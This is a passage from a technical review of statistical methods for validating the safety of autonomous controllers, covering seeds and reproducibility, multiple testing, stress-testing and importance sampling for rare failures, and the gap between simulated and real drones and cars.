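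The MetaDrive simulator could generate new traffic at every reset, even when the tester requested the same numbered scenario. It also kept some internal state if left open between episodes, so earlier episodes could affect later results. Tetteh and Fleming fixed the traffic and started a fresh simulator for each episode. Five repeated episodes then had identical returns, costs and lengths. Their other driving environment, Bullet Safety-Gym, had no working way to set the seed, so they couldn't pair episodes for a matched comparison and instead ran 200 episodes per policy.

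These two faults affect the statistics differently. If the simulator draws fresh traffic independently for each episode, the traffic is one more random disturbance, so the rule for clean episodes still holds, although pairing becomes less effective. If state from one episode carries over into the next, the episodes are no longer independent and the rule fails. A tester can check for both faults by running the same policy on the same trace twice in a row, then again after a few hundred other episodes, and comparing the logs.

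Training results can vary between runs even when the test is repeatable. Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of policies with the same settings and compared catastrophe rates, the share of episodes with a cost above 100, which is four times the budget of 25. The two sets differed by 7.5, 6.8 and 8.2 percentage points on the easy, medium and hard driving tasks. On the four hard-task seeds that both sets shared, the difference was 11.5 points. A training seed doesn't control traffic that the simulator draws independently, so runs with the same seed can still differ. On a racing task, one pair of runs with identical seeds and settings ended with average costs of 32.6 and 12.1, one over the budget and one under it.

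The paper's main improvement is about as large as this retraining noise. On the hard task, with ten seeds per method, the CLIP bonus lowered the catastrophe rate by 12.2 points, from 31.6% to 19.4%. The paper reports an interval of −21.8 to −3.2 points for this change, computed by resampling whole training runs. Treating the 500 episodes per method as independent would give an interval a little over half as wide, roughly −17.6 to −6.9 points. Tetteh and Fleming therefore treat the direction of the effect as detectable but its size as imprecise, which seems right.

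Their earlier paper on the same method, *Seeing Before Colliding*, reported that the catastrophe rate on the medium task fell from 41% to 26%, and called this an externally replicated safety claim. Its interval for the change, −26 to −5 points, is narrower than the ±13 points that 100 independent episodes per method would give, even though the episodes came from only five training runs per method. In the later paper, the rate on the medium task is 26% without the bonus and 28% with it, with an interval for the difference of −8.8 to +14.0 points.

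The two evaluations differed too much for this to be a clean failure to replicate. The earlier one used 20 episodes per policy, random traffic and one simulator that stayed open. The later one used 50 episodes, fixed traffic and a fresh simulator each time, and it tested different trained policies. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate a cause. Still, the 15-point improvement on this task didn't persist under a better evaluation and new training runs, so it isn't reliable.

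The papers also differ on whether the test scenarios were new. *Seeing Before Colliding*, which used a pool enlarged to 10,000 scenarios, describes them as held out from training. But MetaDrive divides the requested scenario number by the pool size and uses the remainder, so scenario 10,000 becomes scenario 0, which is in the training pool, as the later paper acknowledges.

### Testing many policies and many differences

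A policy just over the limit has a one-in-twenty chance of passing a 95% test. If the developers submit ten such policies and fly whichever one passes, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error by the number of attempts. Each of the ten policies then needs 528 clean flights instead of 299 to support the 1% limit. The increase is modest because the required number grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

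The correction for multiple tests is necessary when success in any one test is enough. If the drone must instead pass in all three of calm, breezy and strong wind, the tester can run each test at the ordinary 95% level. An unsafe policy would have to pass by luck in a condition where it is unsafe, and the chance of that is still at most 5%.

With few seeds, a permutation test comparing two methods cannot produce a very small $p$-value. The test measures how often a random relabelling of the runs would separate the methods at least as strongly as the real labels do. With three runs per method, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible one-sided $p$-value is $1/20 = 0.05$, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. With five runs of one method and three of the other, it is $1/56$, or about 0.018.

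Tetteh and Fleming report eight such tests on the racing task. Six reach the smallest possible p-value when each run's score is the average over its last ten rounds of training, and three do when the score comes from the final round alone. A Bonferroni correction for eight tests would lower the significance threshold to $0.05/8 \approx 0.006$, which none of these tests could have reached with any data. With five runs per method, the smallest possible p-value would be $1/252 \approx 0.004$, which is below that threshold.

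### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose a tester wants 299 clean flights in a row and restarts the count after each violation. A policy that violates the limit on 1.5% of flights will reach 299 after about 6,000 flights on average, or five to ten hours of simulation. The tester then has an apparently perfect record for a policy that does not meet the claim.

A less obvious version is to move down the table of allowed violations as the test goes on. The tester stops at 299 flights if there are no violations, and otherwise continues to 473 flights and allows one, then 628 and allows two, then 773 and allows three. Each test is valid alone, but together they pass a policy with a true violation rate of 1% about 11% of the time instead of 5%, because the policy gets four chances. To avoid this, the tester can fix the number of flights in advance or divide the permitted error among the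 planned looks. With four looks at 1.25% each, the tester needs 437 flights without a violation to stop at the first look.

Stopping a test once a policy has more violations than the plan allows doesn't weaken the safety claim, because the policy can no longer pass. Further flights would only waste computing time. But the tester shouldn't then publish the observed violation rate as an estimate. If a test stops at its first violation, for example, one divided by the number of flights overestimates the true rate on average.

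Adding training seeds after seeing the results causes the same problem. *Seeing Before Colliding* first compared its method with and without a "confidence gate", which weakens the CLIP signal when CLIP seems unsure. With three seeds each, the gate's effect on cost had a $p$-value of 0.30. The paper then compared five seeds with the gate to the original three without it, and the $p$-value fell to 0.018, the lowest possible with that many seeds. According to Tetteh and Fleming, the five-seed runs also used a different gate setting and queried CLIP less often, and most of the drop in cost came from those changes rather than the two extra seeds.

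## Searching for rare failures and estimating their probability

Suppose the quadrotor's operator wants to know how often the drone hits the wall, and the true answer is once in 100,000 flights. If a test has $n$ independent flights and each fails with a small probability $p$, the number of failures averages $np$ with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{np}$. The relative error of the estimated probability is then

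$$\frac{\sqrt{np}}{np} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

If one flight in 100,000 fails, estimating the failure probability with a relative error of 10% takes 100 failures, or 10 million flights. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) states the general rule for rare events that estimating a probability of $10^{-r}$ takes about $10^{r+2}$ samples.

Ten million one-minute flights add up to 19 years of flying, which one processor running at 10 to 20 times real time would take roughly one to two years to simulate. A graphics processor running at CRAX's peak rates would need 8 to 25 hours, but detailed simulators can be far slower. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) needed 26 hours to run 2,000 episodes with a commercial truck's driving software. Ten million episodes at that rate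 would take 15 years.

### Finding a failure or estimating its frequency

Developers need examples of failures to repair a controller, while an operator needs the probability of failure to decide whether to fly. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats finding failures and estimating their probability as separate tasks. It divides the first into falsification, which looks for any disturbance trace that breaks the constraint, and a search for the most likely trace that does so.

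A tester who only wants examples of crashes can choose the wind in any way, because anyone can replay the trace and see the crash. But the share of crashes among the chosen flights depends on how strongly the search favored crashes. To estimate the probability of a crash, the tester has to know how much the search changed the probability of each flight and correct for it.

### Optimising the disturbance trace

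The simplest search treats the trace as a list of numbers and the simulator as a function that scores them. For the quadrotor, the score can be the signed margin to the 0.5 m limit. An optimiser changes the trace, reruns the flight and keeps changes that lower the score. A pass-or-fail score would be the same for a flight that cleared the limit by 1 cm and one that cleared it by a metre, so the optimiser could not use it to select changes that bring a flight closer to failure.

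A flight has 3,000 wind values, and an optimiser that sets them directly can make the wind reverse every 20 ms. It's better to have the optimiser choose the random inputs $\varepsilon_k$ of the gust model, so that every gust still builds and fades with the right time constant. The tester can also search over just three numbers, the start, length and peak of a single gust. This is much easier, but it will miss a crash that requires two gusts in succession.

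An optimiser that scores traces only by their margin tends to pick the strongest wind the simulator allows. Corso and colleagues describe scores that also account for how likely each trace is, which steers the search towards plausible failures.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing turns the search for likely failures into a reinforcement learning problem. The learner plays the environment, choosing a disturbance at each step, while the controller under test stays fixed. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), the learner's reward is

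$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the episode ends in a failure,} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one,} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a bonus, $d$ is the distance by which the episode missed a failure, and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability density of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$. Adding the log densities gives the logarithm of their product, so among traces that end in failure, the one with the highest reward is the most likely.

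For the quadrotor's gust inputs, which are standard normal, $\log p$ is a constant minus $\varepsilon^2/2$. A single input of 4 standard deviations reduces the learner's reward by 8 points. Sixteen inputs of 1 standard deviation reduce it by the same amount but add up to four times as much push. The learner will therefore usually select a long, moderate gust over a brief, extreme one.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. They drew the initial conditions for 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft from a statistical model based on radar data. The search then varied how the pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction, using 2,000 simulations per encounter. In 18 encounters, it found a near mid-air collision, defined as the aircraft being less than 500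 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to respond, which made the instruction wrong.

The 18% figure is not a collision probability, because the starting positions were likely to lead to a near collision and the search then picked unfavourable manoeuvres. The densities of two of the encounters also aren't directly comparable, because the encounters had different starting positions and lengths. One combined a fast turn with a fast descent, which Lee and colleagues call operationally very unlikely, yet its density was about twelve times that of the other, a simpler altitude crossing. Any density also depends on how accurately the model represents pilots.

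The method doesn't need access to the controller's internals. Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a compiled program with a hidden state, so they searched over seeds for the simulator's random number generator and replayed them to return to an earlier point in the simulation. Researchers have since applied the approach to other machines, including ships' systems in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

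An extension called differential adaptive stress testing runs two systems side by side and rewards traces on which one fails and the other doesn't. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor. For the quadrotor, the second system could be the reference controller. The search would then target crashes that a controller could have avoided, so the tester wouldn't have to filter out unavoidable ones afterwards.

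### Trained adversaries

The learner in adaptive stress testing is one kind of trained adversary, a policy that observes the system and chooses disturbances to harm it. Many other adversaries come from methods for training robust controllers and are not rewarded for choosing plausible disturbances. For example, the cost-to-disturbance ratio used by Lee and Lee discourages very strong pushes but does not account for how likely a push is.

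An adversary can also use information that has no effect on natural disturbances. In the method by Rao and colleagues, the adversary sees the controller's action before choosing its own. For the quadrotor, this would be a wind that responds to each motor command within the same time step. Training against this adversary is reasonable if the aim is a wide safety margin, but a crash against it is weak evidence that the controller would crash in real weather.

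Rao and colleagues also define the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy could stay safe forever whatever the adversary did. If a flight starts outside this set, even the best possible controller may fail against a perfect adversary, so a crash doesn't show that the tested policy is bad. A flight from the same starting point might still survive ordinary wind.

### Importance sampling step by step

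Importance sampling makes failures common and then corrects for having done so.

1. Choose a proposal, a distribution $q$ of disturbances under which failures happen often.
2. Run $n$ episodes with disturbances drawn from $q$.
3. Give each failed episode the weight $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is the real distribution. A failure that the proposal made 10,000 times as common counts for one ten-thousandth.
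4. Add up the weights of the failed episodes and divide by $n$:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose a single number $z$ describes the main gust in a flight, with positive values for gusts towards the wall. If $z$ follows a standard normal distribution and the drone crashes whenever $z$ exceeds 4.265, the probability of a crash is almost exactly 1 in 100,000.

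Now draw $z$ from a normal distribution centred on 4.265 instead of 0. Half of the flights crash, and the weight works out as

$$w(z) = e^{-4.265\,z \,+\, 4.265^2/2}.$$

A flight that only just crashes has a weight of about 0.00011, and one with $z = 5$ has a weight of 0.000005. The average weight among the crashes is 0.00002, and half of that is the correct answer of 0.00001.

The number of flights needed depends on how much the weighted results vary. Their average square under the proposal is

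$$\int_{4.265}^{\infty} \frac{p(z)^2}{q(z)}\,dz = e^{4.265^2}\,\Pr(Z > 8.53) \approx 5.8 \times 10^{-10},$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. This is 5.8 times the square of the true probability, so the relative variance of one flight's result is 4.8. For a relative error of 10%, the tester needs $4.8/0.1^2$, or about 480 flights. They take 24 to 48 minutes of computing instead of one to two years.

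Importance sampling is harder for a full trace because the weights of all its steps multiply. Shifting inputs that don't affect the crash makes the weights more erratic without producing more crashes. If the proposal moves 100 irrelevant inputs by half a standard deviation each, the average squared weight grows by a factor of $e^{25}$, about 70 billion, and the method becomes useless. A good proposal therefore shifts only the inputs that affect whether a crash occurs. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a fast approximation of a slow simulator to help find such a proposal.

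### How half of the failures can disappear

Suppose the drone also crashes whenever $z$ is below −4.265. A strong gust away from the wall makes the drone lean towards the wall, and it overshoots when the gust fades. The two kinds of crash are equally likely, so the true probability of a crash is now 2 in 100,000.

The tester doesn't know about the second kind and runs the same 480 flights as before. The chance that any one of them has a $z$ below −4.265 is about $7 \times 10^{-18}$, so none will. The estimate again comes out near 1 in 100,000, with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.2 in 100,000. The true value is twice the estimate and lies outside the interval. Running 48,000 flights would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

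The formula is correct. Feng, Sun and colleagues state in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* that the estimate is unbiased if the proposal has a positive chance of producing every failure that the real distribution can produce. A normal distribution meets this condition everywhere. If a crash on the negative side occurred, its weight would be at least 700 billion. That weight makes the average over infinitely many tests correct, but in any test that someone could actually run, the estimate is too low.

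*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls the problem under-coverage and warns that it can produce extremely large weights and even make the estimate collapse. A single flight that contributes most of the total weight is a useful warning sign. In the quadrotor example, though, the missed region is so far away that no large weight appears.

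A tester who knows about both kinds of crash can draw half of the flights around 4.265 and half around −4.265, and weight them by the combined distribution. This gives the correct estimate of 2 in 100,000 with the same 480 flights. A common precaution is to mix in some ordinary flights, drawn from the real distribution. If these make up a tenth of the total, no weight can exceed 10. The 48 ordinary flights limit how much an under-covered region can distort the estimate, but they have only a 0.05% chance of containing the unknown crash.

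Some statistical bounds would at least reveal the gap. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator whose guarantees hold for a finite number of samples, and discusses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound of this kind. The inequality applies only if the weighted results have an upper limit. With the one-sided proposal, the weights have no such limit on the negative side, so the tester can use the bound only after ruling out crashes there.

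### Multilevel splitting step by step

Splitting, also called subset simulation, avoids the weights by breaking a rare event into a series of fairly common ones. If $L_1, L_2, \ldots, L_K$ are closer and closer approaches to the wall, with $L_K$ the crash itself, then

$$\Pr(L_K) = \Pr(L_1)\,\Pr(L_2 \mid L_1)\cdots\Pr(L_K \mid L_{K-1}).$$

Five steps with a probability of 10% each make 1 in 100,000. The adaptive version, which *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) applies to driving, sets the levels as it goes. For the quadrotor it would run as follows:

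1. Fly 1,000 ordinary traces and rank them by closest approach to the wall.
2. Keep the closest 100. The worst approach among them becomes the first level.
3. Copy these traces until there are 1,000 again, and change each copy slightly. If the inputs are standard normal, replacing each $\varepsilon$ by $0.9\,\varepsilon + 0.44\,\xi$, with fresh standard normal noise $\xi$, leaves their overall distribution the same.
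4. Fly the changed traces. Accept a change only if the flight still reaches the level, and otherwise go back to the old trace. Repeat this until the copies have spread out.
5. Rank the flights again, keep the closest 100, and continue until at least 100 flights crash.
6. Multiply the shares kept at each level by the share of crashes at the last one.

In the one-gust example, with crashes only on the positive side, the levels would be at about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72 and 4.265 standard deviations. If the flights at each level were independent, the relative variance would be $5 \times 9/1{,}000$, which gives an error of 21%. An error of 10% would take 4,500 flights per level, or 22,500 in total. The real number is higher because the copies resemble one another, but it's still far below 10 million.

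Splitting requires no proposal distribution, but it requires a score that shows a flight getting closer to failure before it fails. Suppose a gust away from the wall brings the drone no closer to the wall unless the gust exceeds 4.265 standard deviations, in which case the drone overshoots and crashes. The first ranking would then discard every flight with a gust away from the wall, and the estimate would again be half the true value. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with adaptive importance sampling for systems with several separate failure regions.

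The review *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that practitioners in the car industry already use subset simulation and related sampling methods. These practitioners named the large number of variables in a traffic scenario as a key limitation.

### Two experiments on driving

In a well-known 2023 *Nature* paper, Feng and colleagues applied importance sampling by training a neural network to control the traffic around an automated car. The other vehicles normally drove as people do in recorded data, but at selected moments the network could make the most dangerous one attempt a harmful manoeuvre, with a probability that it had learned. Changing only one vehicle's behaviour, and only at those moments, kept the importance weights manageable.

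On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million ordinary episodes of 400 m. In adversarial traffic it crashed in 0.32% of episodes, about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the adversarial crash rate matched the ordinary one within the precision of the test. Reaching a 30% margin of error took 190 million ordinary episodes or, on average, 91,000 adversarial ones. The 91,000 figure leaves out training the network, although the same network also worked for a second car model without retraining.

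This agreement is strong evidence because Feng and colleagues had 234 million ordinary episodes to check against. They also report that in a version where the network learned from traffic it controlled, crashes became more frequent during training but the estimated crash rate was too low. So a rising number of crashes doesn't show that a proposal covers all possible crashes.

They then drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks and reached the same margin of error after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Ordinary testing would have needed more than 20 million tests on each track. Nobody could run that many, so these two estimates lack the independent check that makes the simulation result convincing.

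In a 2026 experiment, Warner and colleagues tested a commercial planner, the software that decides how a truck drives. A vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while the simulator added errors to its perceived position. The diffusion method in the table selects the most dangerous 30% of traces, much as splitting keeps the closest flights. It trains a generative model on those traces, generates new ones and repeats the process.

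| Method | Training episodes | Test episodes | Test episodes with a collision | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | none | 2,000 | 0% | 26 hours |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | 14 hours |
| Diffusion sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | 17 hours |

Both searches found collisions that plain sampling missed, even counting the training episodes. But the percentages in the two lower rows don't estimate how often the truck would collide, because Warner and colleagues didn't weight the results. The plain test comes closest to such an estimate. It had no collisions in 2,000 episodes, so by the $3/n$ rule the collision rate could be as high as 0.15% under the assumed errors.

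Adaptive stress testing produced many similar collisions. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) likewise describes convergence on a single failure as the main drawback of falsification. The traces from adaptive stress testing were also far less likely than those from the diffusion method, and included sideways errors that did not contribute to the collision. In a short tuning run, raising its penalty for episodes without a collision from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the collision rate from 72% to 96%, but made the traces much less likely.

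Warner and colleagues classified four of the nine collisions found by diffusion sampling as unavoidable, because preventing them would have required harder braking than the truck can manage. The braking needed exceeded the truck's limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, so a planner that reacted earlier might have avoided some of them. Torc Robotics, a truck automation company, supported the study and employs three of its authors.

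### Are worst-case tests fair?

Critics of worst-case testing object that a determined search can make almost any controller fail. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. If the test reports only pass or fail, it can't distinguish a careful controller from a careless one. Suppose a bold quadrotor controller crashes when the gust exceeds 3.09 standard deviations and a cautious one when it exceeds 4.265. An unrestricted search reports a crash for both, although the bold controller crashes 100 times as often. Caution can even make a controller look worse, because a drone that inspects the wall at half speed is in the air for twice as long, which gives the search twice as many chances to find a fatal gust.

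Defenders of searching for failures reply that random tests mostly sample easy conditions, and the truck's 2,000 episodes without a failure support them. Estimates of rare-event probabilities also depend heavily on the assumed tails of the distribution, where measurements are scarce. If the real gusts are 10% stronger than the model assumes, a crash at 4.265 model standard deviations happens 5 times in 100,000 flights instead of once. Running enough flights to estimate the model's probability to within 10% does not correct that error. A search for failures depends less on the exact tail, because the controller crashes under the disturbance it finds however likely that disturbance is.

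A worst-case search finds faults well, but it can't rank controllers by risk unless it also reports how unusual the damaging disturbance was. For the two quadrotor controllers, the useful results are 3.09 and 4.265.

### Setting limits on plausibility

A cap on force isn't enough to keep a search realistic, because the adversary can hold the wind at the cap for the whole flight. A minimum on the trace's total probability density still allows one enormous gust if the rest of the flight is unnaturally calm, because the density is highest when every input is zero.

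It is better to limit quantities that the tester can compare with wind records, such as the average gust over any one or ten seconds. In the earlier gust model, the one-second average has a standard deviation of 1.35 m/s, so a limit of four standard deviations would be 5.4 m/s. The tester should also keep the gust's time constant and the links between disturbances that share a cause. Each crash should then be replayed with the reference controller to see whether it was avoidable.

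Warner and colleagues instead limited position errors to the size a safety specification might permit, without measuring the truck's sensors. They argue that a sensor meeting the specification should be at least as safe. This holds for the size of the errors, but their model scores each time step's error separately, so the argument doesn't cover a bias that lasts for a whole manoeuvre.

### When the search finds nothing

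In the other 82 aircraft encounters, the search found no near collision. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether none was possible or the search failed to find one. The $3/n$ rule doesn't help, because it applies to flights drawn at random from the conditions in the claim, and ten thousand flights chosen by an optimiser may all test small variations of the same gust.

A tester can plant a fault in a copy of the controller to judge how strong the evidence is when a search finds no failures. For the quadrotor, the fault could be a 100 ms delay in the controller's response within one narrow range of wind speeds. If the search finds this fault in nine of ten attempts of 2,000 flights each, then finding no failures in the original controller with a search of the same length is decent evidence against faults that are equally easy to find. It is very weak evidence if the search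 finds the planted fault only once in ten attempts. The test should include several kinds of planted fault, because a method that is good at finding strong gusts may be poor at finding a badly timed sensor error.

A very small estimated probability needs the same caution. Before trusting a figure of 1 in 100,000, the tester can use the same method to estimate the probability of a milder event that happens in about 1% of flights, such as coming within 0.7 m of the wall. Plain sampling can measure that probability to within 10% of its value using 10,000 flights. If the two estimates disagree, the method is missing something. Even if they agree, it may still miss a kind of crash that gives no milder warning, so the tester should also start several searches from different kinds of disturbance and add every new failure to the proposal.

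## How simulated results differ from results on the real system

A tester can estimate the simulated quadrotor's crash probability to within 10%, yet the real drone might crash ten times as often, or a tenth as often. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish two errors that such differences can cause in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. False confidence means that a controller passes in simulation but fails in reality. A false alarm means that it fails in simulation although the real system would have coped. False confidence is more dangerous, but false alarms waste engineers' time on faults that exist only in the simulator.

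### The parts of the gap

*E2E-Fly* (2026), which describes a system for training and deploying quadrotor policies, attributes the gap between simulated and real results mainly to dynamics, delays and sensor noise. Motors, other agents and unmodelled disturbances also contribute. Each of these can make a controller seem safer or less safe in simulation than it is on the real system.

| Part | Error that makes the simulation too safe | Error that makes it too dangerous |
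|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | No airflow that pulls the drone towards the wall | A wind force that doesn't weaken as the drone drifts with the wind |
| Actuation | Motors that respond instantly | A thrust limit below that of the real motors |
| Sensing | A range sensor that works equally well on brick and glass | Artificial camera images that confuse a network trained on real ones |
| Timing | A clock that stops while the controller computes | A longer delay than the real one |
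| Other agents | Drivers who always give way | Drivers who never brake |
| Unmodelled disturbances | No vortex from the edge of the roof | No breeze that blows the drone away from the wall |

Simulation probably overstates a controller's safety more often than it understates it. Simulator errors are usually omissions, and most of the omitted effects, such as lag, delay and noise, make control harder. The direction of the error is clearest for unmodelled disturbances, because an extra disturbance rarely prevents more failures than it causes. For errors in modelling sensing and other agents, the direction depends on the controller and the scene.

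Modeling errors can also cancel each other out. The wind model in the quadrotor example ignores both the drone's own speed and the airflow near the wall. If ignoring the drone's speed adds violations in simulation and ignoring the airflow near the wall removes them, the simulated violation rate may be right at one wind speed and wrong at another.

### One small car in four settings

To find out which parts matter, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, replaced simulated parts with real ones step by step. They used a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor on two indoor tracks, and ran it in four settings:

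1. In pure simulation, both the car and its sensor data were simulated.
2. In the virtual scene, a real car drove on a real floor but received simulated sensor data. Motion-capture cameras tracked the car so that the simulator could show the view from its current position.
3. In mixed reality, the real car received real sensor data with virtual objects added.
4. In the real world, nothing was simulated.

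They tested a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands, and a modular system that detected obstacles with the depth sensor, planned a path around them and followed it. A run failed if the car left the road or hit an obstacle. On an easy track layout, neither system failed in any setting. The table shows the failures in the other tests.

| Test | Pure simulation | Virtual scene | Mixed reality | Real world |
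|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, hard layout | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, hard layout | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The first row is a false alarm. A real car in the virtual scene failed just as often as the simulated car, so the simulated motion can't have caused the failures. The simulated images probably did, because the network was trained on real ones. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against real images, and the mixed-reality images scored 0.93.

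In the unfamiliar room, simulation made the same network look more reliable than it was. The network failed in every real run, probably because it handled the new surroundings poorly, while the simulated images left out much of what had changed. The difference between simulated and real images therefore biased the network's results in opposite directions in the two rooms, so no single correction factor could have fixed both.

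Simulation also gave false confidence in the modular system, but the system's structure made the cause easier to find. When the researchers gave its planner the exact obstacle positions, the system had no failures in eight real runs or eight simulated ones, and the distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. Errors in obstacle detection had therefore caused the real failures and most of the difference between the paths.

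Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that pure simulation understates real variability. In every set of purely simulated runs, either all failed or all succeeded, while half of the modular system's real runs on the hard layout failed. A separate set of 95 tests compared how the real and simulated cars responded to identical commands. On left turns, the real car's turning radius had a standard deviation of 7 cm, while the simulated car's did not vary. The simulated car's average radius was also 0.81 m smaller than the real car's 1.79 m. On right turns the difference was only 0.16 m, perhaps because the simulator had been calibrated on right turns.

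Some of the other motion results are hard to interpret. Given the same throttle commands for three seconds, the simulated car reportedly travelled 0.87 m farther than the real one but at a lower average speed. These results contradict each other. The simulated car braked in 16 cm and the real one in 18 cm, but the simulated car also approached a third more slowly, so the shorter distance doesn't show that its brakes were better than the real car's.

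The failure counts are small too. If the modular system's four failures on the hard layout had been distributed at random among the eight real and eight purely simulated runs, the chance of all four occurring in real runs would have been about 4%. The paper notes that its simple tracks and unrealistic graphics may have enlarged the gap. The experiment is better evidence that both kinds of error occur, and that sensing can cause them, than of how often they occur with full-size cars.

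### What 235 driving studies measured

The 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, which shares two authors with the four-setting experiment, covers 235 studies of the reality gap in driving tests. It divides a test into six components: the road scene, other road users, perception, localization (working out the car's own position), actuation, and the computer that runs the driving software. Perception is the most studied part of the gap, while no study treats localization as a main part of it.

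Most of these studies don't measure safety directly. The review counts 107 that compare sensor data or perception results and 96 that compare driving behaviour, but only 34 that report a safety outcome such as collisions or time to collision. More realistic images may not change how the car drives. If the car only just stops in time, a small timing error can change the test result. The simulated collision rate may therefore be wrong even when the simulated images look 90% right.

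Many studies try to reduce the gap without showing that test results improve. Of the 103 studies that only propose a way to reduce it, 45 directly compare simulation with reality and 15 have no substantive evaluation at all. The review also doubts two common remedies:

- **More detail.** Experiments with simplified vehicle models help to show how much detail a given test needs. They don't establish that more detail always makes conclusions more reliable.
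- **Several simulators.** Different simulators can give different results for the same driving system, so some researchers combine them or look for failures that appear in more than one. But simulators can share the same wrong assumption, and their agreement doesn't guarantee agreement with a real car.

Only some of the failures found in simulation also occur on real vehicles. The review doesn't estimate what share do or which direction of error is more common, because it classifies studies without pooling their measurements. It covers only peer-reviewed work, so it may miss unsuccessful methods and much of what car companies know.

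### Evidence from drones

*A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest at IROS 2022, a large robotics conference. Teams designed controllers for a tiny quadrotor in the simulator safe-control-gym, and the organisers then used them to fly a real quadrotor through gates. To keep the simulated drone close to the real one, the organisers ran the drone's own onboard software in the simulator. They checked the match by flying seven test controllers 30 times each, and the real paths differed from the simulated ones by less than 5 cm on average.

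The competitors' own controllers didn't transfer as well. The third-placed team finished the harder simulated courses in 11.6 to 12.5 seconds but took 15.9 seconds in the real flight. The second-placed team was also slower in reality, most likely because its predictive controller and the radio link couldn't keep up with the intended command rate. The simulator set no hard limit on computing time, and Teetaert and colleagues report that controllers needing heavy computation did better than average in simulation but transferred worse. Neither team used a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so the gap isn't limited to learned controllers.

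The apparent gap between simulation and reality depends on the measure. In *ASTER* (2026), a learned policy flew a quadrotor with a hanging load, and its top speeds in reality were within 6% of those in simulation. But a single loop took 37% longer (1.34 seconds instead of 0.98), and a double loop took 9% longer (3.14 seconds instead of 2.87). *ASTER* interprets the smaller percentage as a sign that the policy stays consistent over longer flights. A fixed extra time of about 0.3 seconds per flight would explain both results equally well.

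Two simulators can also agree on an average measure but differ on a safety measure. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) moved a policy from its training simulator to a more detailed one. The penalty for missing the target speed differed by only 13%, but the typical difference in position was 37 cm, and the worst intrusion into an obstacle was almost 10 cm. A 37 cm error would use up most of the example quadrotor's 0.5 m safety distance. The policy then flew about ten of the test cases on a real drone without an intrusion, but ten such flights are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

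In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy righted a fallen drone about as well in reality as in simulation. The largest difference was in how far the drone drifted. The paper attributes this difference mainly to a sensor that estimates motion from images of the ground. Drift may be the most important of these measures for a drone beside a wall.

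Comparing positions and speeds may not reveal that a simulation differs from the real system. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) describes policies that flew through a series of gaps in simulation but failed on the real drone at the second or third gap. After the first gap, the states of the real and simulated drones did not differ significantly. One possible explanation is that the policy's internal memory had already diverged from its memory in simulation. Another is that the first gap left the drone with less room to correct small errors at the next one.

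### Why policies find the simulator's errors

A developer who picks the policy with the highest simulated score tends to pick one whose score the simulator overstates. Suppose 100 candidate policies are equally good in reality, but errors in the simulated physics raise or lower each one's score independently, with a standard deviation of one point. The winner's score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. With 10,000 candidates, it will be almost 4 points too high.

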